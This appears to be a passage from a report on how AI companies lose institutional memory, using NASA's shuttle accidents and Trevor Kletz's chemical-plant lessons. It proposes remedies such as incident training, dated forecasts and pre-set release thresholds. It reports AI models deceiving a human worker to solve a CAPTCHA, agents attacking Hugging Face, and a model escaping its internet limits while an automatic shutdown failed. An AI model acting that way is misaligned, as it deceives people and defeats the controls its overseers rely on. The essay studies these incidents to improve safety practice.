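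NASA's view of the shuttle had also drifted. In 1988 Richard Truly, who ran its space flights, said that NASA would always have to treat the shuttle as a test vehicle, "even many years into the future". NASA stopped describing the shuttle as operational like an airliner, but kept planning as though it could launch the shuttle on or near any date it chose. In 2001 a later senior space flight official testified that NASA had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

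It is hard to say how much of this was due to amnesia. The shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and managers who knew the Rogers report thoroughly might have made the same decisions on the same budget. After the 1996 contract, experienced engineers changed jobs and less experienced ones took over management posts, which would have contributed to generational amnesia, but the Board did not test what these people knew about *Challenger*. Vaughan compares the two accidents and writes that experts misread or ignored early warning signs for years before each. Investigators also find such signs easier to see than the engineers did, because they know that a shuttle was lost.

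The Board said that an organisation's culture can outlast reorganisations and the departure of key people. Newcomers pick up a bad habit by watching their colleagues, but a written lesson that contradicts the habit reaches them only if someone makes them read it.

The Board also criticised how NASA preserved institutional memory. The agency had a database of lessons learned, but managers could choose whether to use it. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, by contrast, recorded the reason for every technical requirement and kept its director in the job for at least eight years. Since 1996 it had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident.

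After the 1986 Challenger disaster, NASA redesigned the faulty joint in the shuttle's booster rockets, and that joint never destroyed another shuttle. The new design worked whether or not anyone on the launch team remembered why it existed. An AI company can sometimes build a lesson into its systems in the same way, for example with a control that automatically stops an agent from leaving its test environment, but it has to keep checking that the control works.

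### Why chemical plants repeat accidents

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer and former safety adviser at the British company ICI, thought that most organisations have no memory of their own. In *Lessons from Disaster*, Kletz (1993) argued that similar accidents recur in the same company every ten years or so, as the people who dealt with the last one move to other jobs. In the book's opening lines, which *Learning lessons from chemical incidents* quotes, he wrote that somebody usually knows how to prevent an accident, but the people running the plant do not use that knowledge.

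Kletz supports this with detailed cases, which illustrate the process well but cannot show how often it happens. Ten years is a rule of thumb, and it would be too long for a company that is growing quickly. If a chemical plant stays the same size and replaces 10% of its staff each year, about 39% of the staff nine years after an accident will have been there when it happened. At OpenAI, hiring reduced the signatories of the 2023 staff letter to about 39% of staff in ten months.

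Kletz proposed keeping a "black book" in every control room, a folder of reports on past accidents. Recruits would have to read it, and experienced staff would look through it from time to time. Kletz also wanted each safety rule to come with the reason for it and an account of an accident it would have prevented. An AI developer could keep a similar folder in the software its staff use to approve a release, covering a dozen incidents in two pages each. It should include what people wrote when each incident happened, since a bare description of an invented reference would not surprise Omar.

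### Telling the newcomers

Frontier developers lose shared memory mostly by hiring people who weren't there for earlier events, so teaching recruits will do more for the company as a whole than slowing departures. A good session would describe an old incident, ask the recruits how they think the staff reacted, and then show them the messages from the time. Omar would probably guess that nobody minded the invented book. He would then see from Helen's message that he was wrong, and he may remember her reaction better because of his mistake. The session should also include fears that proved excessive, such as the worst of those about GPT-2, so that recruits don't conclude that their predecessors were always right.

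Exit interviews and handovers matter most in small teams like OpenAI's long-term safety group, which lost nearly half its members. The interviewer should ask which present practices the departing employee would once have found unacceptable, and where the documents are. People may speak more freely six months later, but by then their view of the company may have changed, as Zarkesh's did after leaving Anthropic, so it is better to hold an interview at each point and date both. A handover can convey more if the successor works beside the departing employee for a few weeks and asks about rules as they come up. Someone who resigns in protest may leave the same day, so at least two people should already know why each important rule exists.

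Former staff can also correct a company's account of its own past. In March 2025, OpenAI published a post on its approach to safety and alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a passage from it in which the company says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and so treated its early systems with caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". OpenAI gave the example of GPT-2, "when we didn't release the model".

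Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release of GPT-2, accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. Brundage said the company had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, much the same method that OpenAI recommended in its post. The 2019 documents support his account of the steps. They show less about how the staff thought about AGI, and Brundage was defending his own work. But anyone who learned the history from OpenAI's post alone could easily have concluded that GPT-2 was never released. It would have taken little effort to send a draft to a few people who were there at the time.

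### Showing veterans their own words

Writing down their forecasts did little to help students in the Nixon study remember them accurately, so people also need to see their predictions again later. Someone else should keep each prediction, ask the person who made it to recall it on an agreed date, and only then show them what they wrote. This works for opinions as well as forecasts, provided the person wrote them in definite terms.

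Before a safety test, the person with the power to stop a release should write down which results would stop it. Once the results are in and the launch date is close, staff can usually find a reason to discount a bad score, and may later believe they had never meant it to count. If a threshold turns out to be wrong, as Anthropic decided about its threshold for autonomous replication, a developer can change it for the next test and record why.

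Kletz's practice of attaching reasons to rules is most useful when somebody wants to relax one. Whoever proposes the change should have to quote the original reason and explain what is different now. Recording the reasons also makes obsolete rules easier to remove. Without them, cautious staff may keep a pointless rule for years because nobody is sure what removing it would do.

Nobody seems to have tested any of these remedies on AI staff. Most of them would probably take little staff time, though the estimates below are rough guesses. For example, two hours of training for 3,000 recruits a year would take 6,000 hours of their time, the equivalent of three or four full-time jobs.

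| Remedy | Who does it, and when | Rough cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching past incidents | A veteran and a trainer, in each recruit's first month | Two hours per recruit | Six months later, recruits know no more than colleagues who missed the session |
| Exit interview | Someone outside the leaver's chain of command, before departure and six months after | Three hours per leaver | A year later, nobody has opened the notes |
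| Overlap | The leaver and successor, in the leaver's last four weeks | A month's salary | The successor cannot explain the team's rules |
| Contact with former staff | Whoever writes about the company's past, before publication | A day or two per document | Former staff have to correct the company in public |
| Dated predictions | Everyone on a project, at the start | Fifteen minutes each | Nobody returns the predictions to their authors |
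| Thresholds set before a test | The person who can stop the release, before the test begins | An hour or two per test | The threshold moves after the results, with no reason given |
| Rereading decision notes | Whoever proposes to relax a rule, before the decision | An hour per rule | Proposals pass without quoting the original reason |

### What AI developers already write down

Developers already publish some of this material in system cards, which are reports released with new models that describe the developer's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, includes a test in which the model, claiming to have poor eyesight, persuaded a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. A recruit who reads this will learn something about what models could do in 2023, but not whether OpenAI's staff found the episode alarming or routine.

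System cards preserve dated test results, but they usually leave out what staff expected before the test, who disagreed about releasing the model, and which precautions the company considered and rejected. Tests also change from one model to the next, so two cards may not be comparable. Developers write their own cards, normally only for models they release, so a model they abandoned as too dangerous may have none.

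A published policy history, such as Anthropic's, preserves the exact wording of old commitments. This makes it a better record than a later summary, as the dispute over GPT-2 shows, but it seldom includes drafts or staff objections. A newcomer can therefore find out what the company promised without learning how seriously people took it.

Incident databases cover more companies but in less depth. The best known, the AI Incident Database, has collected cases of harm or near-harm since 2020, mostly from news reports, so incidents that stayed inside a company are probably missing. More entries in a given year may only mean that journalists wrote more about AI. The reports also tend to include little about causes. For example, news reports alone would not have explained why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

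Older industries have partly solved both problems. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Chemical engineers write up accidents for one another in the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, which Kletz helped to start, and explain what to do differently. Its archive held almost 300 papers by 2019. AI developers could contribute to something similar without revealing how they train their models, although lawyers may object to a company describing its near misses while it is being sued.

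### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. In October 2026, he announced in an essay in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that after three and a half years, he was among the company's longest-serving employees. He must therefore have joined in about the spring of 2023, which makes him a newcomer by the cutoff of the end of 2022.

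Robinson's essay says that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The company releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and fixes it. Robinson argues that this guarantees regular failures, which become larger as models become more capable. He quotes Paul Christiano, who had warned of a real risk of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near future. Christiano co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. If he is right, the company might not survive an error to learn from it.

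In Robinson's main example, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, but a model in training later got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff, but its automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI had evidently remembered the attack and acted on it, so this was a failure of engineering or testing more than of memory.

Robinson's essay calls for AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that one person's mistake is not enough to cause a disaster. Robinson writes that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", and that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of safety in aviation or nuclear power, or of managing risk in the financial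 system.

A spokesperson for OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Many commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were more interested in Robinson's motives, and complained that people get rich at AI companies, leave, and then raise moral objections. Others replied that people without money can rarely afford to speak out. Robinson's shares may be a reason to check his claims, but they don't affect whether the automatic shutdown failed.

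The comparison with older industries is also useful for memory, with some reservations. NASA and Kletz's chemical plants had professional safety staff and decades of experience, and they still repeated mistakes. Specialists from such industries could teach AI companies how to investigate accidents and pass on the results, but they would be new to AI and would need someone to tell them what its researchers used to expect. A few specialists may also be unable to change how everyone else works. In Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson says that OpenAI's "culture is broken", and the Columbia Board found that a culture can persist after the people in it are replaced.

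### Evaluators inside the companies

Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, AI executives said after a White House meeting that they would bring in outside analysts, as Japan Today reports. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

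These evaluators do not report to the executives whose decisions they study, so they can keep a record that managers cannot rewrite. If they write down this winter what staff consider an unacceptable risk, someone can compare it with what staff say in 2028. METR works at both companies and could notice if one quietly dropped a practice the other had kept, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow.

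The evaluators are much weaker as witnesses to the past, because most of them arrived in autumn 2026. They can learn about 2023 only from documents and veterans, and their employee-like access may not include the founders' old emails. Redactions could also remove the part of a report that a later reader most needs. If a company ended the arrangement, the evaluators might have to hand back their notes. The agreements should specify who keeps the unredacted record, for how long, and who may read it.

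Evaluators can also get used to risky practices. Bank regulators rotate their examiners partly to keep them from growing too close to the bank, but rotation also removes the people who remember how things were. A sensible compromise is to replace evaluators gradually and have each new one read the old notes. Even then, outsiders may miss a problem. Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in response to the fatal *Apollo 1* fire of 1967, and the panel was almost 30 years old when it approved of the effects of the 1996 contract.

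### A record of one expectation

A useful record can fit on one page. Suppose that Helen and Omar's company lets agents run commands on computers that hold customers' data, but a person has to approve every command. On 7 December 2026, Helen and Omar write:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | A person approves every command |
| Kind of statement | Internal rule, not a public promise |
| Reason | Agents took unauthorised steps in 3 of 200 test runs |
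| When to relax it | At most 1 unauthorised run in 1,000, over at least 5,000 runs, and automatic shutdown works in five drills out of five |
| Forecast that the company will relax it within two years | Helen 70%, Omar 20% |
| Objection | A product manager thinks people will soon approve commands without reading them |
| Review | 7 December 2028, by someone who did not write this page |

In March 2028, a manager proposes that people check only every tenth command. The manager has to quote the page and compare it with the latest evidence. Agents have taken unauthorised steps in 4 of 6,000 runs, or 1 in 1,500, which meets the condition. But the automatic shutdown failed in one of the five drills. The company repairs it, repeats the drills successfully in June, then relaxes the rule and records its reasons in a dated note.

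In December the reviewer first asks people what they remember. Helen recalls putting the chance of relaxation at 90%. The company did relax the rule, so the outcome counts as 100%, and her recall score is (90 − 70) ÷ (100 − 70), or 0.67. Omar correctly recalls saying 20%, so he scores 0. A recruit who joined in the autumn says people have only ever checked one command in ten, which fits generational amnesia. The reviewer then shows all three the page and adds the case to the training for recruits.

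The reviewer also checks whether the decision was sound. The company's reasons date from the time of the change, so the change looks like justified updating. But the threshold was too easy to meet by luck. If the true rate had been exactly 1 in 1,000, the company would still have had a 29% chance of seeing four or fewer unauthorised runs in 6,000. The threshold in the next record should require more runs or fewer unauthorised ones. The product manager's objection was also right. The logs show that by early 2028 people typically approved a command in two seconds, so the old rule had been protecting customers less than anyone supposed.

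Each record might take ten hours over two years, so a company could keep a dozen a year but not one for every rule. It should choose practices that it would face pressure to relax and where a mistake would be serious.

Papworth and colleagues caution that people who know about a change may not behave any differently. A company should therefore track what its staff do after reading an old record, as well as whether they read it. Here, the page led to a three-month delay in a change while engineers repaired the shutdown. If several years of reviews never delay or alter a decision, the company may be like NASA in the 1990s, which kept receiving accurate descriptions of its problem but did not fix it.
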